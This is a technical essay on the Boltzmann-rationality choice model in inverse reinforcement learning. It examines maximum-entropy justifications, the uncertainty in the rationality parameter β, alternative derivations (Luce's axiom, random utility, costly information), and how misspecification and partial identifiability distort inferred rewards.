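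Learning from experience raises a further difficulty. Before anyone has seen a raven, maximising entropy over the colours of 101 ravens makes each equally likely to be black or not, independently of the others. If the first hundred are black, conditioning on this still gives a probability of one half that the last is black. Williamson says that the observations make those hundred colours certain and also impose a constraint that the next raven is very probably black. That gives a sensible answer, but he leaves the exact constraint to statistical inference, perhaps using confidence intervals, so the learning happens there rather than in maximising entropy.

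### Judy Benjamin

Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem (1981) replaces the average with a conditional probability. Private Benjamin has landed in a swamp divided into four equal areas. Red headquarters company occupies one and Red second company another, and the Blue army holds the other two in the same way. She gives each area a probability of .25. Then she learns over the radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are three to one that she is in the headquarters area. Maximising entropy gives:

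| | Red headquarters | Red second | Blue headquarters | Blue second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | .250 | .250 | .250 | .250 |
| After | .351 | .117 | .266 | .266 |

Her probability of being in Red territory has dropped from .50 to about .47, although the message was only about where she would be within it. It dropped because a three-to-one split has a lower entropy than an even one (0.56 compared with 0.69), so Red territory now counts as exp(0.56), or about 1.75, equally likely areas, while Blue territory still counts as two. As with the middle face of the three-sided die, any odds except even ones would lower the probability of Red, and none would raise it.

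Williamson thinks the complaint begs the question, because it assumes that she should keep Red and Blue equally probable if the evidence allows. Maximising entropy is meant to spread probability evenly across the four areas, not to preserve earlier opinions. A good reason to keep Red and Blue equal would be another constraint. But this doesn't explain why her probability for Red should stay at .50 before she receives a message that can only lower it.

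Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, defends the answer on different grounds. He argues that Benjamin is being charitable to her informant, by assuming that the report leaves out nothing relevant, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. According to Yu, Vasudevan's justification also uses an enlarged space of the kind that Skyrms proposed.

We can see how counting produces the drop by imagining 1,000 soldiers who land at random in the four areas. Of all the ways they could land that put three quarters of the soldiers in Red territory in its headquarters area, most put about 467 soldiers in Red. A three-to-one split is less likely among many soldiers than among few, so conditioning on it favours outcomes with fewer soldiers in Red. Benjamin's probability of being in Red is therefore about .47 if she is one of the 1,000, but it is still .50 if the odds describe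 1,000 earlier soldiers and she landed independently of them.

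## Does reward inference inherit the conflict with conditioning?

The two methods conflict when someone uses maximum entropy to revise an opinion. A Bayesian learner in reward inference doesn't do this. It uses the Boltzmann rule only as a likelihood, which is the probability of a choice given a reward function, and it revises its beliefs about the reward function by ordinary conditioning:

P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward) × P(reward).

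Maximum entropy may have been used to derive the first factor on the right, but it isn't used in the update. The learner observes an event, such as "she took the scenic route", rather than an average, so it can condition on the observation directly.

The driver with a scenic 22-minute route illustrates this. With β at 0.5, the learner's probability that she values scenery starts at .50, then rises to .77 if she takes the scenic route and falls to .14 if she doesn't. The learner expects her to take it with probability .57, so the expected posterior is .57 × .77 + .43 × .14 ≈ .50, which matches the prior. The law of total probability therefore holds, and the Friedman–Shimony theorem raises no difficulty.

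Ziebart and colleagues separate the two steps in the same way when they predict a taxi's destination. They maximise entropy once, to fit the weights, and then apply Bayes's theorem to the first part of a trip, with a prior over five destinations. In their illustration, a westward start makes the three eastern destinations very improbable, and the prior mostly determines the relative probabilities of the other two.

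A consistent update isn't evidence that the likelihood is right. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) note in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the Bayesian framework accepts any model of how people choose, including one in which they choose perfectly apart from occasional lapses. Each model gives a different likelihood, and conditioning works equally well with all of them.

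### Maximising entropy again

The conflict returns if the learner maximises entropy again each time new evidence arrives. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2018) describes a robot that watches patrols from a fixed vantage point and has to learn their preferences quickly enough to slip past them. After each learning session, the robot combines the new feature averages with the old, weighting each by its number of trajectories, and maximises entropy subject to the combined averages.

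If the robot sees complete trajectories, it ends up with the same weights as a learner that processes all the data at once. This is a reasonable way to estimate weights, and Arora and colleagues prove a bound on its error. But the forecasts the robot makes along the way can't be those of a Bayesian who considers the trajectories exchangeable, for the reason Seidenfeld gave for die tosses.

A further problem arises when part of a patrol is out of sight. The robot guesses the missing steps using its current weights, and later sessions carry forward the averages computed from that guess. The robot therefore keeps treating an early guess as if it had observed those steps. A Bayesian learner would revise the guess along with the weights.

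### An estimate treated as certain

A learner can also condition correctly on choices and still be overconfident because it treats an estimated β as known. Suppose a designer sets β to 0.83 from the 50 choices described earlier. A difference of one standard error in either direction would have given 0.64 or 1.06.

The learner then watches someone choose between A and B, but it knows only that one of them is better by one point. Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favor of A by exp(β), and each choice of B divides them by the same factor. If the person picks A 15 times and B 5 times, the odds that A is better are about 600 to 1 with the lower β and 40,000 to 1 with the higher one.

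Ramachandran and Amir acknowledge the problem in a footnote to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which introduced the Bayesian approach. They say that the probability of the evidence should also depend on the rationality parameter β, but that "it will be simpler to treat" β as just a parameter. Their learner therefore computes a posterior over the reward but not over β.

### A mixed population

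A fixed β can do more harm when people differ in reliability. Take an invented population in which everyone values three options at 0, 1 and 2. Half of them choose at random and the other half have a β of 2. The Boltzmann formula gives these shares:

| | Option worth 0 | Option worth 1 | Option worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | .333 | .333 | .333 |
| β = 2 | .016 | .117 | .867 |
| Pooled | .175 | .225 | .600 |

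A learner that sees only the pooled shares and assumes everyone has a β of 1 infers the reward gaps from the log odds between neighbouring options. Computed from the unrounded shares, these log odds are about 0.26 and 0.98. The learner therefore infers that the upper gap is nearly four times as large as the lower one, although everyone in the population regards them as equal. Assuming a different β would rescale both gaps without changing their ratio. More data wouldn't help either, because the wrong rewards fit the pooled shares perfectly.

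If we rescale the inferred rewards so that the worst option is worth 0 and the best is worth 2, the middle option is worth 0.41 instead of 1. A robot that used these values would give up the middle option for a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best option and a 70 per cent chance of the worst, even though that gamble is worth only 0.6 to anyone in this population.

The distortion arises because people with different values of β tend to pick different options. Nearly everyone who picks the worst option is choosing at random. By Bayes's rule, the average β is 0.09 among people who pick the worst option, 0.52 among those who pick the middle one and 1.44 among those who pick the best. The random choosers therefore have the most influence on the lower gap, and they make it look small because they treat all options alike.

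With a single β, the logarithm of an option's probability rises linearly with its reward. With a mixture of βs, it curves upwards, because its slope at each reward is the average β of the people who would pick an option with that reward. The proof of the Friedman–Shimony theorem also averages exponentials, which represent opinions that one person might come to hold, and it relies on the upward curve of the average to show that it cannot be flat. In reward inference the exponentials describe different people, and their average cannot be another exponential. The parallel is only algebraic, and neither Friedman nor Shimony was writing about choice models.

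Ziebart and colleagues fitted one "collective utility function" to 25 cab drivers, so any differences in how carefully the drivers chose could have distorted the weights in this way.

Pairwise comparisons make the error easier to detect. If the same population compares two options at a time, the log odds are 0.80 for each one-point gap and 1.05 for the two-point gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds for the two-point gap should be the sum of those for the one-point gaps, or 1.60. No reward function fits all three comparisons, so a learner with data on every pair could detect that its model is wrong.

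People may also want different things. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that when they do, a model trained on pooled comparisons may not rank responses by their average value to people, even with unlimited data. But the paper assumes that all annotators have the same β.

### A prior over each person's β

The Bayesian fix is to treat β as another unknown. The learner gives each person a separate β, puts a prior on it, and conditions on that person's choices. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) does this for people steering a mobile robot through zones with different traffic rules. The robot starts with a uniform prior over preferences and levels of expertise, and updates both with each demonstration.

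In the mixed population, a learner that saw each person choose many times could tell the random choosers from the reliable ones. The reliable people's log odds are 2 for both gaps, so the learner would correctly infer that the gaps are equal. But if each person chose only once from the three options, a mixed population with equal gaps and a uniform population with unequal gaps would fit the pooled shares equally well. The learner would have to rely on its prior to choose between them, however many people it observed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* deals with annotators whom the learner sees only once, and uses the time they take to decide as additional evidence.

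Uncertainty about β also changes how much a learner should conclude from an inconsistent record. Suppose someone chooses A 12 times and B eight times, and the learner again knows that one of them is better by a point. Bayes's rule gives these odds:

| Prior for β | Odds that A is better |
|---|---|
| Certainly 1 | 55 to 1 |
| Uniform from 0 to 3 | 4.6 to 1 |
| Uniform on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 10 | 1.9 to 1 |
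| Either 0 or 2, equally probable | 1.01 to 1 |

A learner that is certain β is 1 has to treat either the eight choices of B or the 12 choices of A as mistakes by a fairly reliable person. If it is unsure about β, it can instead conclude that the person is choosing more or less at random, in which case the record contains little evidence about what they want.

The last three priors all allow for uncertainty about β but give noticeably different odds. We can't choose among them by maximising entropy alone, because a prior that is uniform in β isn't uniform in log β, and choosing between the two scales means choosing a base measure. Ramachandran and Amir appeal to maximum entropy to choose a prior over rewards. Using the principle once, before any evidence arrives, doesn't conflict with conditioning, but the designer still has to defend the scale. The prior matters most when people are inconsistent.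 If the person had chosen A 19 times out of 20, the odds would be more than 9,000 to 1 with any of the four priors.

The repair creates another problem for anyone who adopted the Boltzmann rule because it maximises entropy. The forecast for a person with a given β is still a Boltzmann distribution, but the average over several values of β is not. The mixed population's average reward is 1.43, and the highest-entropy distribution with that average is (.144, .286, .570). That distribution has an entropy of 0.958, while the pooled shares have an entropy of 0.947.

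A forecaster who announces the pooled shares also gives up maximum entropy's protection against the worst case. If a person has the same average reward but never picks the worst option, her expected log loss is 1.07, compared with 0.958 for the maximum entropy forecast. To justify this risk, she needs evidence that people differ in reliability, and the average reward doesn't provide it.

### What choices leave open

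Even with a separate β for each person, choices determine only the product of β and a difference in reward. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) shows that if people share a reward function, their choices determine the ratios between their βs without any separate test of reliability. The choices don't determine the overall scale, so the designer has to set it by convention. If she instead fixes β at a wrong value, the inferred rewards have the wrong scale, as *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) notes for models of competing players.

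In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate the reliability of crowdworkers who compare items. They shift the rewards to average zero, rescale them so that their squares average 1, and adjust the workers' βs to compensate. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) uses a different convention, in which reward weights can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Shejole and colleagues also allow β to be negative, for workers who tend to pick the worse item. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that choices then determine rewards and βs only up to a common rescaling that may reverse the sign of both, so reliable workers who like an item produce the same data as contrary workers who dislike it. The paper's algorithm resolves this by trusting every worker equally at the start, so that a reliable majority pulls the first reward estimate in the right direction.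 The assumption that most workers are reliable thus enters through the starting values instead of a stated prior.

The ambiguity is much worse if reliability can vary between comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that any reward function that ranks each pair as the majority does then fits the data perfectly, given suitable values of β. If people can also lean towards one option by default, any reward function at all will fit. Neither a prior over rewards nor more comparisons of the same kind removes the ambiguity. Giving each person a single β avoids it, but only by assuming that a person is equally reliable in every comparison, and that assumption also needs evidence.

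Horter and colleagues do let β vary between comparisons, but they set it using a language model rather than inferring it by conditioning. The model judges whether the response an annotator chose reflects a cognitive bias, and β is lower when bias seems likely. Because β depends on the choice, the formula no longer gives a proper likelihood. If response A is better by one point, and β would be 0.9 if the annotator chose A and 0.1 if she chose B, the formula gives A a probability of .71 and B a probability of .48, which add up to 1.19. The method may still reduce the influence of biased answers, but it does so by reweighting the evidence, as Horter and colleagues describe it, rather than by Bayesian updating.

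### One reward function or many

Full conditioning keeps a probability for every combination of reward function and β, but many methods return only the best-fitting combination. The algorithm of Shejole and colleagues returns one reward for each item and one β for each worker. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues try both approaches. They had more than 15,000 possible combinations of preferences and expertise, so they kept between five and 20 sets of preferences and paired each with six levels of expertise. The robot can compute a probability for every combination on this short list, but a real person may not match any of them. Their other method avoids this limitation by searching a continuous range for the most probable combination, but it discards the uncertainty.

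Even when the right combination was on the list, 20 simulated demonstrations weren't enough to distinguish the two lowest levels of expertise. The estimates improved when the robot saw up to 40.

Researchers settle on one answer largely because Bayesian inference can take so much computation. The original Bayesian algorithm may have to work out the best course of action thousands of times as it tries different reward functions. Bajgar and colleagues instead propose values for the actions and derive the rewards by subtracting the expected value of what comes next from the value of each action. This takes much less computation and lets them sample from the full distribution over rewards in environments with continuous states, where an earlier Bayesian method had to assume the general shape of the distribution in advance. Their likelihood still uses a fixed rationality parameter.

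Ramachandran and Amir advise against using the single most probable reward function, because the distribution over rewards typically has several peaks. They prove that a robot minimises its expected loss by doing whatever is best for the mean reward function under that distribution.

When β is uncertain, however, this mean depends on the convention for the scale of the rewards. Suppose the learner gives probability .52 to the hypothesis that A, B and C are worth 1, 0 and 0, and .48 to the hypothesis that they are worth 0, 1 and 0.5. On this scale, A has a mean reward of .52 and B has .48. If we apply the convention of Shejole and colleagues to each hypothesis, A's lead over B under the first becomes 2.12, while B's lead over A under the second becomes 2.45. B then has the higher mean reward, so the robot would choose B instead of A. We can't learn which scale is right from the person's choices,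 because changing β can offset any change of scale.

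## Do other derivations of the same rule stand on firmer ground?

Psychologists and economists used the Boltzmann rule long before anyone worked on IRL, and most didn't derive it from the principle of maximum entropy. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has "many possible motivations". The best known are an axiom about odds, a theory of hidden disturbances to reward, and a theory of costly information. Each starts from a claim about how people choose that experiments could refute.

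### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom in the late 1950s. Write p(a, A) for the probability that a person picks option a from the choice set A, and p(B, A) for the probability that they pick something from a smaller set B within A. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state the axiom as

p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A) for every a in B.

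Suppose a driver can take one of two motorway routes or a route through town. Luce assumed that the probability of her taking the first motorway route equals the probability of her taking either motorway route, times the probability that she would choose the first if she had only those two. He also assumed that each option in a pair has some chance of being chosen, and the proof from these assumptions takes four steps.

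1. Let B contain only a and b. The axiom gives p(a, A) = p(a, B) × p(B, A), and the same for b. Dividing one by the other cancels p(B, A), so the odds between a and b are the same in A as when they are the only two options. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
2. Pick any option z as a reference, and let v(a) be the odds of a against z. In a set containing a, b and z, the odds of a against b are v(a)/v(b). By step 1, they are the same in sets without z.
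3. The probabilities in any set are therefore proportional to v. Since they add up to 1, p(a, A) = v(a) / Σ v(b), where the sum runs over all options b in A.
4. Every v is positive, so we can write it as exp(α), with α = log v.

The result looks like the Boltzmann rule, but α is only the logarithm of some odds, and the axiom doesn't connect it to reward. Bobu and colleagues explain that we get the Boltzmann rule if we also assume that v is an exponential function of reward. Someone whose v equals the reward satisfies the axiom too. That person picks options worth 1, 2 and 4 with probabilities of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and a Boltzmann learner would infer that the three rewards are equally spaced.

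Luce described his axiom in 1977 as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues support this by dropping the assumption that every option has a nonzero chance of being chosen. They prove that the axiom then holds exactly when a person keeps only the options they rank highest and breaks ties among those by Luce's formula. The values of α describe how ties are broken and needn't be related to the ranking. Simon's satisficer can satisfy the axiom if he ranks options only as acceptable or unacceptable. So the axiom doesn't imply that people make mistakes, let alone that worse mistakes are exponentially rarer.

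Gérard Debreu published the standard counterexample in 1960, and *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) gives it in its familiar form. A traveller who is indifferent between a bus and a train takes each half the time. The operator adds a second bus, identical except for its colour. The axiom keeps the odds between the train and the first bus even, so each of the three options gets a third, and the share of trips by bus rises from a half to two thirds. The study of duplicate routes described earlier looked for this effect in people's choice of paths. It would be more natural for the train to keep its half and the buses to share the rest. Debreu's objection applies to Boltzmann rationality because Boltzmann rationality satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) mistakenly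 says that it violates this condition.

An experimenter can test the axiom without knowing anyone's rewards by offering choices from several overlapping sets. A single set isn't enough, because any positive probabilities fit if we set v equal to them. With three options, she can offer each pair as well as the full set, which gives five independent probabilities. If the axiom holds, two reward differences determine all five. The mixed population of careful and random choosers in the previous section would fail this test, even though every individual in it would pass.

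### Hidden disturbances

In random utility models, a person always picks the option that is best for them at that moment, but the learner sees only part of what makes it best. Each option has a reward r(c) plus a hidden disturbance, and the person picks the option with the largest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in 1927, with disturbances that follow a bell curve.

The Boltzmann rule follows if the disturbances are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side:

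P(X ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x))

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof and credits the result to Eric Holman and Anthony Marley. Let the total for option c be r(c) + X(c)/β. The option with the largest total is also the one with the smallest value of

T(c) = exp(−X(c)) / exp(β r(c)).

If X has a Gumbel distribution, exp(−X) is distributed like the waiting time for an event that is equally likely to happen at any moment. T(c) is then the waiting time for an event that happens at the rate exp(β r(c)). The probability that a given event happens first is proportional to its rate, so option c comes first with probability proportional to exp(β r(c)), as the Boltzmann rule states.

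Yellott also proved that with three or more options, no other distribution of independent disturbances gives Luce's rule. For pairs, some other distributions also give the rule, and a bell curve nearly does. Suppose we scale bell-curve disturbances so that a one-point lead wins 73 per cent of comparisons, as in the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. A three-point lead then wins 97 per cent of comparisons instead of 95, a difference that would be hard to detect. The models differ more on rare events. A response that loses one comparison in 400 is six points better under Bradley–Terry, but only 4.6 points better if the disturbances follow a bell curve.

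It isn't obvious why the disturbances should have this distribution, and Matějka and McKay say that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological justification. The best attempt is probably Yellott's. He imagines someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk, and then between ten identical servings of each. The chance of choosing coffee should presumably be the same both times. In a random utility model, each serving has its own disturbance and only the best cup of coffee matters, so the largest of ten disturbances must have the same distribution as a single one, apart from a shift. Among the models Yellott considers, only those with Gumbel disturbances have this property for every number of copies.

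The condition is appealing, but it covers only the case where every option has the same number of copies. If coffee, tea and milk have shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and we add only a second cup of coffee, coffee's share rises to 67 per cent, so Debreu's objection applies here too. The natural response is to drop the assumption that the disturbances are independent, since a traveller who doesn't feel like taking a bus today will avoid buses of both colours. If the two buses share one disturbance, the train's share stays at one half. Debreu's example therefore counts against independent disturbances but not against random utility in general.

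Yellott describes another test, based on a theorem of Luce's. Suppose options are worth 0, 1 and 2, β is 1, and we ask people for the worst option instead of the best. If they pick the smallest total, the Boltzmann rule no longer holds:

| Named as worst | Option worth 0 | Option worth 1 | Option worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest reward plus disturbance | .702 | .245 | .053 |
| Boltzmann rule with rewards reversed | .665 | .245 | .090 |

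The Gumbel distribution isn't symmetrical, so reversing the disturbances gives a different rule. Yellott notes that the rule stays the same if people reverse only the rewards when they look for the worst option. A designer who asks annotators to mark the worst of three responses has to decide whether they reverse the disturbances too.

### Mistakes or tastes?

A disturbance doesn't have to be a mistake. In ACCESS Magazine, the economist Daniel McFadden recalls starting from a population with a distribution of tastes, in which a change in an option's cost makes some people switch to another alternative. The probabilities in this model describe differences in what people want.

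The distinction matters when a robot acts on the inferred rewards. Take the driver with routes of 20, 22 and 30 minutes and a β of 0.5 per minute, and suppose a robot now drives her by the 20-minute route every day. Her past choices could have arisen in two ways. If her slower trips were mistakes, the robot saves her an average of 35 seconds a trip. If she took the slower routes only on days when something made them better for her, she loses the equivalent of 38 seconds a trip.

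The taste interpretation also explains the extra 0.69 that causal entropy gives to a pair of equally good roads. One of the two will usually suit a commuter better on a given day, and with Gumbel disturbances and a β of 1, her average gain from having both roads instead of one is the same 0.69.

### The cost of finding out

In Matějka and McKay's model, the chooser doesn't know what the options are worth. She can ask any questions she likes to find out, but asking lowers her payoff by λ times the average reduction in her uncertainty, measured by entropy. Entropy is a natural measure if each yes-or-no question lowers her payoff by the same amount. Asking until she is certain is rarely worthwhile, so she sometimes picks a worse option, even though the model assumes no mistakes of execution or hidden tastes.

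To see where the exponential comes from, suppose she has default probabilities q and can move to other probabilities p at a cost of λ D(p‖q). Maximising

Σ p r − λ D(p‖q)

gives the earlier formula with a base measure, in which P(c) is proportional to q(c) exp(β r(c)), with 1/λ in place of β. The starting weights now describe the person and not the mapmaker's list.

Cundy and Filan attribute a derivation of this kind to Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, who modelled an agent that spends energy to change its prior probabilities. If the agent starts out indifferent between its actions, the result is the ordinary Boltzmann rule. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) compares two such planners, one given a bonus for entropy and the other penalized for departing from a default policy. The two are equivalent when the default is uniform over a fixed list of actions,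 so using the entropy bonus in effect means assuming that people have no habits.

Matějka and McKay go further and derive the starting weights. In their model, q(c) is how often the person picks c on average over all the situations she might face, and it depends on her beliefs and on the price of information. For example, suppose a commuter's usual road is worth 0.5 every day. A back road is worth 1 on days when there is a football match and 0 on other days, and she has to look up whether there is a match. If λ is 0.455, she uses the back road this often:

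| Share of days with a match | Back road on match days | Back road on other days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | never | never |
| 40 per cent | .56 | .13 |
| 50 per cent | .75 | .25 |
| 60 per cent | .88 | .44 |
| 80 per cent | always | always |

On a match day, the rewards of the two roads are the same in every row. The plain Boltzmann rule therefore predicts .75 and .25 throughout, which is right only when her beliefs favour neither road. In the first and last rows she doesn't bother to look. A learner that ignores starting weights would conclude from the first row that she thinks the back road is worse even on match days, though she would take it if she knew about the match. In the 60 per cent row, the learner would estimate the back road's advantage on match days at 0.89, when it is actually 0.5.

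Habits can also mislead a learner in simpler ways. Cundy and Filan describe someone who wants to cross a city and chooses between walking and taking a taxi, without thinking of borrowing a friend's bicycle. They wouldn't want a learner to infer that this person likes sitting in taxis.

The theory's weak point is how it measures cost. Matějka and McKay say that their results "depend crucially" on it. For instance, a penalty on squared departures from the default would make the probabilities rise linearly with reward. The choice between Shannon's entropy and the sum of squares arises here too, but as a question about the cost of thinking, which experiments can address. The theory also assigns the same cost to every yes-or-no question, although an annotator presumably finds it harder to check a proof than to check whether a reply is polite.

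### What β measures

β has a different meaning in each derivation:

| Derivation | Meaning of β | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom with v = exp(βr) | A conversion from reward to log odds | The axiom doesn't say |
| Random utility | The inverse of the disturbances' spread | More uniform tastes or steadier judgement |
| Costly information | The inverse of the price of information | Easier access to facts |
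| Maximum entropy | The multiplier on the observer's constraint | A higher average reward |

In the random utility model, the standard deviation of the disturbances is 1.28/β, so a β of 0.5 per minute corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.6 minutes. Jeon and colleagues describe β as a measure of how rational the person is, which fits only if the disturbances are mistakes. A group of people with varied tastes can have a low β even if each of them always gets what they want. Someone who finds information hard to acquire also has a low β, even though she is behaving as rationally as she can.

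These meanings lead to different predictions. If a navigation app starts showing drivers live travel times, β should rise if it reflects how hard it is for drivers to get information, but should stay the same if it reflects how much their tastes vary.

### Higher stakes and new options

The derivations also disagree about what happens when more is at stake. Suppose someone has three options worth 0, 1 and 2 that look alike before she investigates, and chooses the best with probability .616, which corresponds to a β of 0.83. Then every reward doubles:

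| Assumption | New probability of the best option |
|---|---|
| Disturbances stay the same size | .817 |
| Disturbances double too | .616 |
| Price of information stays the same | .817 |
| Amount of information stays the same | .616 |

The last row comes from an earlier version of the theory, by the economist Christopher Sims, in which people can process only a fixed amount of information. Matějka and McKay prefer a penalty on information to a fixed limit, because a penalty lets people attend more closely when the stakes are high. Luce's axiom makes no prediction here, since it relates choices from different sets of options and doesn't cover changes in the options' rewards.

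The principle of maximum entropy makes no prediction either. An observer who follows Jaynes recalculates β after learning the new average reward, and would accept either .616 or .817. That is reasonable for a rule about what an ignorant observer should believe. The other derivations are theories about people, and an experiment that doubled the rewards could show some of them to be false.

The theories differ more clearly in what they predict when an option is added. In Matějka and McKay's model, a traveller who knows beforehand that two buses are equally good treats them as one option, so the problem in Debreu's example doesn't arise. A new option can also make an existing one more likely to be chosen. The commuter in the top row of the table never uses the back road, because only one day in five has a match. Suppose the city opens a stadium road worth 2 on ordinary days and −2 on match days.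 Checking the fixture list is now worthwhile, and on match days she takes the back road 99 per cent of the time. No random utility model allows this, because in those models adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen.

The costly-information derivation makes a prediction that an experimenter could test without knowing the payoffs. If only a third road's payoff differs between two days, and the commuter has the same beliefs before checking on both days, the odds of choosing the first road over the second must also be the same.

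### Several routes to one formula

The derivations of this formula are less independent than they look, so their agreement adds less support than it seems to. Yellott showed that, with three or more options, Luce's axiom and independent Gumbel disturbances describe the same choices, so evidence against one is evidence against the other. The derivation from costly information gives the same formula only when the options look alike beforehand. Each derivation also needs a strong premise to get the exponential: constant odds and an exponential scale for Luce, the Gumbel distribution for random utility, and Shannon's entropy as the measure of cost for costly information. We have little reason to believe any of these premises before testing them on people.

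The formula's popularity also does not show that it is right. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, point out that every logistic regression on choice data implicitly assumes the formula. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, warned that researchers could use or misuse the model "without reference to choice theoretic foundations".

Still, these derivations put the rule on firmer ground than the entropy argument does, because they show when it should hold. An annotator who compares two anonymous responses in random order has no reason to favour the one on the left, so her starting weights should be equal. If she also finds all comparisons about equally hard to judge, the derivation from costly information gives a reason to expect the Bradley–Terry formula. Drivers' routes are a much worse fit, because drivers have habits and know a lot about the roads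 before they set out. Many of their routes also overlap for most of their length, so whatever makes one unattractive on a given day will usually affect the others too.

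## How far can a wrong choice model mislead, in theory?

Two problems limit what a learner can find out about rewards. The first is partial identifiability. Even with exactly the right choice model and unlimited data, several reward functions may predict the same behaviour, and the learner can't tell which is the person's own. The second is error due to misspecification. If the assumed choice model doesn't match how the person really chooses, the learner may also rule out the true reward function and settle on a false one.

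*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses both problems for a learner with unlimited data. It treats a choice model as a function from rewards to policies, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its Boltzmann model applies the exponential rule to the value of taking an action and then behaving optimally. Its maximum causal entropy model uses the soft values described earlier instead.

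### What behaviour leaves open

Skalse and Abate prove that under either model, a person's policy determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. One is potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows s, γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in a café and 0 everywhere else. The change adds 9 to the reward for entering the café and subtracts 10 from the reward for leaving it. If the person leaves at the next step, discounting reduces the subtraction to 9, so the total value of the visit stays the same.

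The other change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a shortcut works half the time. A driver who gets a reward of 4 when it works and −2 when she is stuck values it at 1 on average. So does a driver who gets −10 when it works and 12 when she is stuck. They will use the shortcut equally often, even though the second driver prefers being stuck.

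Neither change matters to a robot that acts in the same environment with the same discount factor. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by these changes and a positive rescaling. A model of perfect choice determines the reward less precisely, because two reward functions can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. The person's mistakes therefore help the learner infer the reward, if it models them correctly.

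The ambiguity becomes harmful when conditions change. If the shortcut starts to work 60 per cent of the time, it is worth 1.6 to the first driver and −1.2 to the second. A robot that had inferred the second reward function for the first driver would start avoiding the shortcut just as it became more attractive to her. A rise from 50 to 51 per cent would be enough if the two rewards in that function were −1,000 and 1,002. The same problem arises in the café example if the discount factor falls to 0.8, because the subtraction then counts for 8 instead of 9 and each visit gains a spurious point.

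Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order in a given environment, and 1 if they rank them in reverse order. A small distance guarantees that a robot that acts on one reward function loses little as measured by the other. Skalse and Abate prove that if the probability of any outcome differs even slightly between the old environment and the new one, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour include pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless the person's actions make no difference to what happens next.

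This describes the worst case, and a designer who penalises large rewards would exclude the most extreme examples. Watching the person in more than one environment also helps. If we also saw the driver when the shortcut worked 60 per cent of the time, and found that it was then worth 1.6 to her, only rewards of 4 and −2 would fit both observations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. Their algorithm chooses where to ask for the next demonstration, and needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than rival methods to learn an equally transferable reward. Their main guarantee requires the reward to be a weighted sum of known features and the demonstrator to follow the assumed model. If she departs from the model, the guarantee gains an error proportional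 to how far she falls short of the model's optimum.

When the designer can't vary the environment, the learner can still choose cautiously among the rewards that fit the data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm whose worst-case loss over those rewards is, with high probability, within any chosen margin of the smallest achievable. This is the same minimax reasoning that the forecaster used against Nature, applied to rewards.

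### Which errors are harmless?

Suppose the learner assumes a choice model f, but the person really follows a different model g. Skalse and Abate call f robust to misspecification with g if three further conditions hold:

- Whenever f applied to one reward function gives the same policy as g applied to another, the two reward functions are equivalent.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
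- The model f never gives the same policy for two reward functions that aren't equivalent.

The definition does not specify what "equivalent" means. In the stricter version, equivalent reward functions rank all policies in the same order, while in the looser version they only need to have the same best policies.

For the stricter version, their theorem about Boltzmann rationality is exact. Fix the environment and the discount factor, and let b(β) be the Boltzmann model with rationality parameter β. Let B be the set of all Boltzmann models in which β may be any positive function of the reward function. Then for every β > 0,

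b(β) is robust to misspecification with g if and only if g is in B and g ≠ b(β).

A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model will infer a reward function equivalent to the person's only if she is Boltzmann-rational too, though her β may differ from the assumed one. She must behave as the model would for some reward function that ranks policies as hers does. Such a reward function differs from hers only by shaping, by moving reward between outcomes, and by rescaling. The first two don't change the behavior the model predicts, and rescaling the rewards is equivalent to changing β.

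A wrong β is therefore the only error that is harmless to the ranking. This holds only if β is the same in every situation and for everyone whose choices the learner pools. The mixed population of careful and random choosers violated this condition, which is why it produced false reward gaps. The corresponding theorem for maximum causal entropy has the same form, with the weight on entropy in place of β.

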